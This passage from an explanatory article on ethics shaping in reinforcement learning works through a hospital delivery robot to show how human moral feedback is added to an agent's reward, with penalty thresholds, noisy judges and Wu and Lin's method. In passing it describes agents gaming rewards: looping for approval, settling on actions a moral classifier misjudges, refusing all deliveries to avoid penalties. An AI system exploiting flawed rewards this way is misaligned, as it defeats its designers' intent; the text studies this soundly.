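# Ethics shaping: adding human moral feedback to the reward of a reinforcement learning agent

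## How human moral judgements enter an agent's reward

Ethics shaping is a machine learning technique for training an artificial agent to do a job without acting unethically. The agent learns from a reward, a number it receives after each action, which usually measures only progress on the job. Ethics shaping adds a second number that represents human moral judgement. People supply this judgement through records of their own behaviour, approval or disapproval, choices between two courses of action, or labels on examples. Wu and Lin (2018) named the technique in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted the designer of a shopping robot, for example, to be able to concentrate on shopping and rely on data about how ordinary people act to teach the robot everyday decency.

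### Reinforcement learning in one hospital corridor

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. For example, the agent might be a robot that delivers parcels in a hospital. Its state is its position in the corridors, and its actions include moving one square forward and turning left. After each action, the environment puts the robot in a new state and gives it a reward. In this example, every step subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward, and arriving at the right door adds 20. The robot can reach the door in 4 steps by pushing past a patient in the corridor, or in 6 steps by a route that disturbs nobody.

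The task reward is the number the environment gives the agent for progress on the task, without regard to ethics. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The 4-step route has a return of 20 − 4 = 16, and the 6-step route has a return of 20 − 6 = 14.

Many systems also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

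r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a single reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. An agent that reaches the reward in 15 steps collects 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps collects 0.84. Discounting therefore favours short cuts even when the steps carry no penalty. The sums for the delivery robot omit discounting, which is the same as setting γ to 1.

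A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, where "expected" allows for chance making the same policy do better on some runs than on others. To find such a policy, many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. One square from the door, the robot's last move has a Q-value of 20 − 1 = 19. Going back along the short route, the earlier moves are worth 18, 17 and, at the junction where the routes part, 16. The first move of the long route is worth 14 if the robot then follows that route to the end. A robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore takes the short route, past the patient.

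The robot starts without any of these figures. It tries actions, some of them at random, and after each one it shifts its estimate of that action's value slightly towards the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Over many episodes, the 20 at the door feeds into the estimates for earlier squares, one square at a time, back to the junction. A penalty at one square affects earlier estimates in the same way, so a moral judgement about a single moment can change a choice the agent makes several steps earlier.

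### What a task reward leaves out

Wu and Lin give the example of an agent whose task is to obtain a drug. If the reward depends only on whether the agent has the drug, the agent can earn it by robbing the pharmacy. In their second example, an agent that minimises its travelling time passes an injured person without stopping. The learning algorithm has worked as intended in both cases, because it has found a policy with a high return. The designer put nothing into the reward that a robbery would reduce. Murphy treats the same omission as a form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in ways the designer did not want. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its user forgot to rule out killing people.

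A designer could write the missing penalties by hand, but Wu and Lin object that the list has no obvious end. A supermarket robot would need rules about elderly customers who want help, lost children and wet floors, each with a penalty of a sensible size. Wu and Lin also object that the right judgement depends on the situation, so a penalty that made sense when someone wrote it may not make sense later. This second objection also applies to learned penalties, unless somebody keeps collecting new judgements.

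The form that ethics shaping takes is an addition:

new reward = task reward + ethics term

Wu and Lin define the new reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ as R(s, a, s′) + H(s, a, s′), where R is the task reward and H is the added term. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change, because it still receives one number per step. But the two terms have to share a unit, so whoever adds them decides, deliberately or not, how many steps of delay are worth accepting to avoid disturbing a patient.

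Policy shaping, the main alternative, leaves the reward unchanged and alters the agent's choice of action directly. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues), for instance, treats a person's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best in a given state, and multiplies the resulting probabilities by the agent's own.

### Where the ethics term comes from

The most direct way to get a reward from human judgement would be to have a person type in a number after every action. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is usually impractical because it takes too much labour, the agent has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to keep their numbers consistent. Researchers therefore collect information that people give more naturally and use a formula or a trained model to turn it into a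 number.

A demonstration records the states a person encountered while doing a task and the action they chose in each. If nurses who set out from the robot's junction nearly always take the long corridor, the ethics term can reward the robot for doing the same. Each record is informative because, at every state, the person passed up all the other actions. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured this in a small grid world. With five queries allowed for each kind of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards that still fitted the answers.

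A demonstration doesn't show the reason for the behaviour. Nurses who take a long corridor may do so for a patient's sake or because the coffee machine is there. Kaufmann and colleagues list three further problems with inferring a reward from demonstrations: the method needs people who can do the task well, the agent struggles to outperform them, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The last problem matters a great deal for ethics, because a nurse in a hurry may squeeze past a patient and still object when a robot does it.

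Evaluative feedback avoids that difficulty because the person judges what the agent has just done and need not be able to do the job. It can also cover bad behaviour that no decent demonstrator would show. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines such a rating as a map from a piece of behaviour to a value, for example −1 or 1, or a mark out of 10. From a bad rating, the agent learns that something was wrong but not what it should have done instead. If the rating covers a whole episode, the agent also doesn't learn which step led to it. Rating single steps solves that problem but is tedious. Ratings also shift with the behaviour the person has already seen. Someone who has watched the robot shove three patients aside may well approve when it only brushes against the fourth.

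A human's judgement of "wrong" must also be converted into points before it can be added to the reward. Griffith and colleagues had to do this to compare their method with ordinary reward shaping. They tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points and kept whichever value gave the highest game score, which was 100 for a small version of Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger, a game about crossing a road. An ethics term has no such score to tune against, because it is meant to correct the task reward.

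Pairwise preferences replace the mark with a choice: a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two stretches. Equal totals mean an even chance. A gap of 2 means that the judge picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time. A program then searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Kaufmann and colleagues find that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but each one carries little information, and the learned reward may latch on to some irrelevant feature that happened to go with the preferred option.

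The model has two drawbacks when used for an ethics term. Adding the same amount to both totals leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices whether the better option is acceptable or merely the lesser wrong. The size of the gap between the totals also depends entirely on how often judges contradict themselves or one another, which reflects how clear the case is but is little guide to how grave it is. If every judge prefers the route that avoids the patient, a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 10 for the other route both rank the routes correctly, but they may produce different behaviour when added to a task reward.

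Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons narrow down the reward further than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops can. In their experiments, they used a maze where touching lava was by far the worst outcome. Randomly chosen pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons taught the learner nothing. Emergency stops, which cluster just before the lava, did better. Serious moral violations are presumably rare in most behaviour too, so whoever collects comparisons to teach an agent about them has to choose the pairs carefully. Larian and colleagues also generated their feedback from a known reward, with a teacher who never erred, whereas people will make mistakes.

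The remaining source is a moral classifier, a model that learns from human labels to predict whether a described action is wrong. Its main advantage is that people do the labelling once, and the classifier can then score every action the agent takes, including those that no person sees. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar approach from 2022, in which Cosner and colleagues trained a main reward model on comparisons and a separate safety model on people's good-or-bad verdicts on single actions. However, the classifier has only the description to go on, and "Robot passes patient" fits both a patient who stepped aside and a patient who fell. A single output also doesn't show where the labellers disagreed. The classifier will make mistakes too, and an agent that maximises its return over many episodes is likely to settle on actions the classifier misjudges, because wrong actions that escape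 the penalty earn more reward than those that are penalised.

Metz and colleagues trained agents on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. Judgements about whole groups of similar situations generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked better in a swimming task.

More data of the same kind will not always help, either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two different rewards can lead to the same expert behaviour or the same preferences, and then no quantity of demonstrations or preferences can tell them apart. This is harmless as long as every candidate reward leads to the same policy where the agent works. But if the patient in the robot's hospital always stands in the short corridor, "keep away from patients" and "keep away from that corridor" fit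 every judgement that anyone could give there, and the difference shows only when the robot moves to another building. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if a second environment allows contrasts that the first does not. Their remedy is to teach in several well-chosen environments.

### Faster learning and different behaviour

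Ethics shaping is a form of reward shaping, which means adding a term to an agent's reward to change what it learns, usually to speed up learning. Early in training an agent acts more or less at random, so a delivery robot rewarded only for reaching a door at the end of a long corridor may take a very long time to find it. A designer can help by giving the robot a fraction of a point for each step that brings it nearer the door. The designer still wants the trained robot to take the route it would have taken without the extra reward, and counts any change in that route as a fault. Murphy mentions a similar fault in a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

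Ethics shaping also adds a term to the reward, but for the opposite purpose. Wherever the way of doing the job that earns the most task reward is wrong, the ethics term has to change which policy is optimal, because the trained robot should take a different route from the one it would learn from the task reward alone. If the term only sped up learning, the robot would learn to use the patient's corridor sooner.

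## When an added ethics term changes the best policy

Ng and colleagues proved that some rewards added to speed up learning leave the best policy unchanged. Such rewards can't serve as an ethics term, which must change the best policy when that policy is unethical.

Each is built from a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

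F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. If the potential rises towards the delivery robot's door, a step back loses whatever the step forward gained. The theorem guarantees policy invariance, meaning that a policy is optimal for the task reward plus F if and only if it is optimal for the task reward alone.

### Why the potentials cancel

On a route of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the added rewards come to

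(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel and leave

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over a route of any length, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy starts from the same state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. The same sum applies from any later state s, where the optimal Q-value of every action falls by Φ(s). Because that amount doesn't depend on the action, the best action stays the same.

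If the robot's junction has a potential of 5 and the door has a potential of 0, without discounting, the added rewards total 0 − 5 = −5 on either route. The short route's return falls from 16 to 11 and the long route's from 14 to 9, so the robot still takes the short route and pushes past the patient. The potentials of the squares in between don't change this total. For example, a designer might give the patient's square a potential of −10 to keep the robot out. Moving there from the junction then adds −15 to the reward, but moving on to a square with potential 0 adds 10, so the total is still −5.

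The potential's being zero at the end matters because an agent can often influence which final state it reaches, so a potential left over there can change its choice, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. If the robot's state recorded whether it had pushed past anyone, the designer could give "delivered after pushing past a patient" a potential of −5 and "delivered without" a potential of 0. The long route would then win by 9 to 6, but this potential is just a penalty of 5 applied on delivery.

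Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that potential-based terms are still the only ones guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the guarantee has to hold for a much smaller set of environments. In a particular environment, other terms can preserve them too, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all the reward changes that do so for a given task. For instance, a penalty of 1 for pushing past the patient is not potential-based, because it lowers the total for one route and not the other, but the short route still has the higher total, 15 to 14. So an ethics term must not be potential-based if it is to change the best policy, but that alone is not enough.

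### When every optimal policy is unethical

Policy invariance means that adding a potential-based term to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. This is useful when the task reward already ranks the policies correctly, because a badly designed term can't change the best policy. But if every policy that is optimal for the task is unethical, the optimal policies will still be unethical after a potential-based ethics term is added, however sound the moral judgement behind it.

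When two routes earn the same task reward, even a tiny ethics penalty can decide which is best. If the quiet corridor also took 4 steps, both routes would return 16, and a penalty of 0.01 for pushing past the patient would make the quiet corridor the better route. The milk-fetching task that Wu and Lin used has 48,620 tied routes. Success in such a task is weak evidence that the same ethics term would work where behaving ethically reduces the agent's task reward.

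A potential-based term cannot break a tie between two routes, because it changes both returns by the same amount. It may still affect which of the tied routes the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same learning updates as one that starts with Q-values based on the potential. The potential therefore acts like a set of initial estimates, which the agent corrects with experience.

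### How large a penalty has to be

Without a tie, the ethics term has to outweigh the return gap, which is how much more task return the best unethical policy earns than the best ethical one. For the robot, the gap is 16 − 14 = 2. With a penalty of c for pushing past the patient, the long route is better only if

16 − c < 14, so c > 2

At c = 1.9 the optimal policy pushes past the patient on every trip, and at c = 2.1 it never does. Therefore, if an ethics term has no effect in an experiment, the moral judgements behind it may be good but the term too small.

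The threshold depends on the building, not on how bad the act is. If construction lengthens the quiet route from 6 steps to 16, its return drops to 4 and the gap grows to 12. A penalty of 5, which was enough before, no longer changes the best policy, although the patient minds just as much. Doubling every task reward also doubles the gap. Discounting raises the threshold for harm that comes late. With γ at 0.9, a penalty 10 steps after the decision counts for only 35 per cent of its full value.

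### Judgements that are rare or mistaken

So far the robot has paid the penalty every time it pushed past the patient, and at no other time. Human judgement is less dependable. Let q be the chance that anyone judges a trip at all, t the chance that a judge flags the unethical route as wrong, and f the chance that a judge flags the permissible route as wrong. If each flag costs c, the short route has an expected return of 16 − cqt and the long route 14 − cqf. The long route is better only if

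c · q · (t − f) > return gap

Suppose staff judge half of all trips, and flag 80 per cent of the short ones they judge and 20 per cent of the long ones, perhaps because the robot sometimes blocks a trolley. Then q(t − f) is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and c has to exceed 2 / 0.3, or about 6.67. If the judges never make a mistake but see only one trip in 20, q(t − f) is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and c has to exceed 40. In this comparison, the required c is lower when staff judge more trips, even though they make mistakes.

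If f equals t, the flags carry no information about which route is wrong, and no penalty works. If f is greater than t, every increase in c makes the short route more attractive. This could happen if staff resent slow deliveries and flag the long route more often. Collecting more of their judgements would only measure the same bias more precisely.

Fair judges can have the same effect if they see one route more often than the other. For example, t might stay at 0.8 and f at 0.2 while people see half of the long trips but only a tenth of the short ones, because few staff use the patient's corridor. The average penalty is then 0.1 × 0.8 × c = 0.08c for the short route and 0.5 × 0.2 × c = 0.1c for the long route. The considerate route gets the larger penalty even though each judge is right far more often than wrong.

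Mistaken flags also limit how large c can usefully be. Suppose that the robot can refuse a delivery, for a return of 0 and no flags. In the first example the long route has a return of 14 − 0.1c, so with a penalty above 140 the robot gets a higher return by staying parked. The range of penalties that work, from 6.67 to 140, is wide in this example, but it narrows as f approaches t. Once f reaches seven eighths of t, any penalty large enough to keep the robot out of the patient's corridor also stops it delivering.

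An agent learns slowly from rare penalties, even when they are large enough on average. With the perfect judges who see one trip in 20, and c set at 50, the short route's expected return is 16 − 2.5 = 13.5, just below 14. But the robot gets 16 on 19 trips out of 20 and −34 on the other, and there is a 36 per cent chance that its first 20 short trips all go unpunished.

Now suppose the robot keeps one estimate for each route and, after every trip, moves that route's estimate a tenth of the way towards the return it received. A single fine lowers the short route's estimate from 16 to 11, and the robot switches to the long route, though it still tries the short one occasionally to explore. Nine unpunished trips on the short route bring its estimate back above 14, and the chance that the next nine all go unpunished is 63 per cent. So, more often than not, the robot soon goes back to pushing past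 the patient until somebody catches it again. Smaller adjustments would make the estimate steadier, but the robot would need many more trips to learn.

### Approval that pays for going in circles

Rewarding good conduct instead of punishing bad conduct creates a different problem. If staff give the robot 3 points each time it turns onto the safe path, it can step onto the path, step back to the junction and step on again. In this reward cycle, the robot loses 2 points for the two steps in each loop and earns 3, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, delivering the parcel is never the best next action, because doing another loop first always earns more. Discounting may not solve the problem. With γ at 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 points, while going straight to the door by the long route is worth about 16, including the points for approval.

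The best-known case is an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Approval from human trainers has also led agents to repeat a cycle of actions that keeps earning reward.

A potential removes the incentive to loop. If the safe path has a potential of 3 and the junction and the door have 0, the robot gains 3 points on joining the path and loses 3 on leaving it, so it now loses 2 points overall on each loop. But the robot also loses the 3 points when it reaches the door, so the long route scores 14 again, less than the short route. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement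 Learning*, but the total for the loop cannot favour looping.

Another remedy is to give the approval bonus only once per episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus avoids repeated rewards but can still change which route an agent prefers. An ethics term is meant to change that preference, and the bonus does raise the long route's total to 17, against 16 for the short one. However, the robot can also step onto the safe path, collect the 3 points, walk back and push past the patient, for the same total of 3 − 2 + 16 = 17. A larger bonus raises both totals equally, so the designer has to withhold it until the robot has completed the safe path. Penalties are simpler because a term that only subtracts reward cannot make a loop worthwhile if it wasn't already.

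### Advice about actions

Moral judgements are usually about what an agent does, whereas Φ(s) rates only where it is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the potential to actions in 2003. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) set out their formula in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum along a route still collapses, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs from action to action. To recover the original ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before it chooses. If turning into the quiet corridor has a potential of 5 and turning into the patient's corridor 0, the learned Q-values are 14 − 5 = 9 and 16, and adding the potentials back gives 14 and 16. The advice can steer the robot towards the quiet corridor early on, while its estimates are still poor, but not in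 the end. A programmer who forgets to add the potentials back turns the advice on its head, because the short route then leads by 7 points instead of 2.

People rarely think in potentials. They are more likely to say that a certain action deserves a point. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert such advice in 2015. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second set of values, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed. Once these values settle, they satisfy

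Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The agent thus receives the advice as a reward, yet every payment is a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at zero everywhere, there would be nothing to add back, and the optimal policy would be safe.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The amount to add back is the current potential, which is no longer zero when the agent makes its later choices. They tested the uncorrected method on a grid of four squares, where reaching the goal earned 1 point and an adviser gave 1 point for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent failed to settle on the best route, and more exploration early in training did not help. Adding the current potential back restored the best route, but it also made good advice slow the agent down. The potentials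 kept falling after the agent had received its shaping rewards, so the correction counted against the advised actions.

Behboudian and colleagues count it as a flaw that advice can change the final policy, but advice about right and wrong should be able to do so. Converting the advice into potentials offers no advantage for this purpose. Once the potentials settle, it amounts to adding the advice to the reward directly, with the same threshold to clear and the same risk of cycles.

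Their fix is a form of policy shaping. The agent learns Q-values from the task reward alone. When it chooses an action, it adds a bonus for following the advice, multiplied by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over training. With this method, the agent recovered from the bad advice in the four-square grid and learned faster with good advice in a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task. In the small grid, fading out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50 worked best, but a designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot tell which period to use.

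Fading out ethical advice defeats its purpose. If the advice adds 5 points to the quiet corridor at full weight, the robot prefers that corridor only while 14 + 5 × weight is more than 16, or when the weight is above 0.4. Over a 50-episode fade, a robot that already knows its Q-values behaves considerately for about 30 episodes and then starts pushing past patients. Anyone who inspected it early in training would be misled about how it behaves later.

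### Newer methods that protect the task

Most later work on shaping also tries to keep extra rewards from distorting the task. Forbes and colleagues showed in 2024 how to convert almost any bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policies. Their basic method adds the bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the last step. A moral penalty converted this way would be cancelled at the last step, so it would not change which policies are optimal for the robot.

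*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. The bonuses rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. With the refund method, the agent never scored. The final deduction has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ at 0.99, a 1-point bonus at the start requires a deduction of about 23,000 points after 1,000 steps. Fading out the bonus also failed. The score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero, halfway through training, and did not recover.

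Their own method estimates how good each action is for the task and corrects the bonus only where it would change the ranking of actions. It scored higher than the earlier methods that leave the best policy unchanged, and one version also beat the uncorrected bonus. They also prove that some rewards that leave the best policy unchanged cannot be written in the potential-based form the earlier methods use. In the delivery robot example, a penalty of 10 on the short route would change the robot's choice, so the method would raise that route's reward until the penalty no longer did so.

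Two papers take the potential from an AI model. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses models that interpret images to help improve the potential throughout training. The latter notes that policy invariance holds whether or not the potential is correct. A model's moral judgement, however good or bad, therefore could not change the optimal policy through the potential.

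According to the second paper, the theorem covers which policies are optimal but not how quickly an agent finds one, so a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. An agent that stops training early may therefore still behave in the way a potential-based ethics term rewards. This good behavior is fragile, because further training on the same reward would tend to remove it.

### A weight that makes every optimal policy ethical

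The guarantee that ethics shaping needs is the opposite one, and Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove it in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the task reward separate from an ethical reward, which is negative when the agent breaks a norm and positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on both counts. The agent then learns from

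task reward + w × ethical reward

If at least one ethical policy exists, some weight w is large enough to make every optimal policy ethical. The agent then also does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

The proof relies on the fact that a finite environment has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Each unethical one falls short of the ethical policies in ethical return, so a large enough w cancels any lead it has in task return. To rule out one unethical policy, w has to exceed

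lead in task return / shortfall in ethical return

and the largest of these ratios is the threshold. For the delivery robot, with an ethical reward of −1 for pushing past the patient, it is 2 / 1 = 2, the return gap again.

Checking every policy would take far too long, so the algorithm first finds the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one value of w. This takes roughly n log n times as long as solving the task for a single reward, where n is the number of policies on the hull. The algorithm then picks the two policies with the highest ethical returns and calculates the weight at which the top one overtakes the other.

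Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) work through an example in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Arriving earns 20 and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent has an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin +1. Three policies lie on the convex hull:

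| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w > 7. With a weight of 6, the agent stops hurting others but still does less than it could with the rubbish. In the earlier paper, the ethical rewards were ten times larger and the threshold was 0.7, so a weight can be interpreted only alongside the scale of the ethical rewards. With a weight of 0.71, just above that threshold, a standard learning algorithm settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

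The guarantee holds only if a single policy achieves the best possible result on both norms and praise. If the robot could earn 2 points of praise only by breaking a norm with a penalty of 1, a larger w would push it towards breaking the norm. The designer also needs a model of the environment good enough to compute the convex hull, and by then the algorithm has already found the ethical policy that the agent is supposed to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) relies on the same guarantee but has the agent learn separate Q-values for the task and for compliance, and combine them using the weight when it chooses an action.

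The most important condition is that the ethical reward is right. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write it by hand from explicit norms, partly because they doubt that observing people is enough, since an agent that copies human behaviour may pick up habits that are not ethical. If fallible judges supply the ethical reward instead, a large weight guarantees only that the agent does what those judges flag least. When they flag the considerate route more often than pushing past the patient, the agent pushes past the patient.

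A single weight also cannot produce every compromise. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that changing the weight yields only policies on the convex hull. In the hospital example, a third route might take 5 steps and disturb the patient on six trips out of ten, for a combined return of 15 − 0.6w. The short route beats it below a weight of 2 and the long route beats it above 2, so the robot never takes it, even if the hospital would consider it a fair compromise. The same paper notes that expected returns let good episodes make up for bad ones. Where no policy avoids every violation, an agent trained on averages may accept one terrible episode in exchange for many clean ones.

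According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' later work ranks several values and never puts the agent's own task first. The agent finds the policies that do best on the highest value, then uses the next value to choose only among those policies. Saving time can then never justify violating a higher value, but mistaken judgements do more damage. If staff flag even a few of the robot's considerate trips and never flag a parked robot, a robot that puts their judgement first will not deliver anything.

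## Learning ethics from ordinary behaviour: Wu and Lin's milk and driving agents

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote their ethical reward by hand, partly because people have unethical habits. In 2018 Wu and Lin instead assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to do, so records of ordinary behaviour can teach an agent what to avoid.

Wu and Lin offer this as a cheaper alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from demonstrations of the task itself. Teaching a supermarket robot that way requires recordings of people shopping in supermarkets. These are expensive, and if only a few people supply them, the robot may learn those people's quirks. Recordings of people jogging, strolling or wandering about a shopping district are much easier to get. The people in them have different goals, so Wu and Lin expect biases tied to any one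 goal to fade and shared conduct to remain. They restrict the method to moral decisions that do not depend on the agent's task, such as helping an injured person or not hitting an animal on the road.

### From counted actions to a human policy

The algorithm starts with a tally of how often people took each action in each state. It turns the tally into a human policy, which gives every action a probability. The formula for this comes from Griffith and colleagues, who devised it for a judge's "right" and "wrong" labels.

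The formula has one parameter, C, the probability that a label is correct. If C is 0.95, a "right" label is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely for the best action as for any other. Each "right" therefore multiplies the odds that an action is best by 19, and each "wrong" divides them by 19. Only the difference matters, so let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. For an action considered on its own, the probability that it is best is

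C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this comes to 361 / 362, or 0.997. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the person has a single best action in mind for each state. An action can be that one only if none of the others is, so praise for the others counts against it:

P_human(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

The sign ∝ means that the program scales the results so that they add up to 1.

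Wu and Lin treat every recorded action as a "right" label, because people usually choose what seems best to them. This gives no "wrong" labels, so they subtract the average count in each state from each action's count, which gives the rarer actions a negative score. The paper has no worked example of the formula, but suppose four people pass through a square. Three turn left, one goes straight on, and nobody turns right or goes back, so the average count is 1. Once the scores add up to zero, the formula reduces to 19 raised to the power of the score.

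| Action | Count | Score | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 2 | 361 | 0.997 |
| Straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | 0.053 | 0.00015 |
| Back | 0 | −1 | 0.053 | 0.00015 |

A quarter of the people went straight on, yet the human policy gives that action a probability of 0.3 per cent. Subtracting the average from the counts doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the counts. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) notes that Cederborg and colleagues studied in 2015 how policy shaping should treat an action that nobody has commented on. In Wu and Lin's version, an action that nobody took ranks below every action that somebody took.

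The human policy also becomes more certain as data accumulate, even if people stay just as divided. If 60 people out of 100 turn left and 40 turn right, the counts differ by 20, and the odds for left are 19²⁰ to 1, a number with 26 digits. Wu and Lin argue that decisions involving ethics become clearer with more data, but under this formula every other decision in which one option has even a modest lead also becomes clearer.

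Such confidence made sense for Griffith and colleagues. Their judge knows the best action and only occasionally gives the wrong label by accident, so a large majority of "right" labels is enough to identify it. But people crossing a square have different destinations, and there may be no best action for them to agree on. Even in their own games, Griffith and colleagues had to ensure that there was a single best action by taking 10 points off the reward for all but one when several were equally good.

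The value of C matters too. Wu and Lin call it the confidence level of human feedback, although Griffith and colleagues had warned that C measures how consistent the labels are with the best action, not how confident anyone is in them. Trusting people's morals is not enough reason for a designer to set C high. With C at 0.55, the four people in the table would produce probabilities of 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20, which describe what they did much more fairly.

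Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when the agent's estimate of C is wrong. A simulated judge commented on half of the agent's actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. An estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, but an estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games. They still advise against overestimating C by much, because the agent may end up with a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. Wu and Lin fixed C at 0.95 in all their experiments.

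### Comparing the agent with people

The algorithm next needs the agent's own policy in the same form. It gets one from the Q-values:

P_agent(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / (sum of e^(Q(s, j)/T) over all actions j)

T is called the temperature. The lower it is, the higher the probability of the action with the highest Q-value. At the delivery robot's junction, the Q-values are 16 for the patient's corridor and 14 for the quiet one, and with T at 1 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Wu and Lin use these probabilities only for the comparison with people. The agent itself takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from an occasional random move, so this robot would push past the patient more often than 88 per cent of the time.

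The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones:

D = sum over all actions a of P_agent(a | s) × ln(P_agent(a | s) / P_human(a | s))

D is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the agent favours actions that people hardly ever take. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses the same divergence to assess how closely language-model agents match human choices in psychological tasks. It treats correct performance as a separate question, which it can examine in the 17 tasks out of 25 that have a clear best answer. Wu and Lin have no separate measure of what is right. They use two thresholds to pick out the differences from human behaviour that they regard as moral:

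- If people take the action with a probability below a threshold close to zero, and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the ethics term is a penalty of c_n × D.
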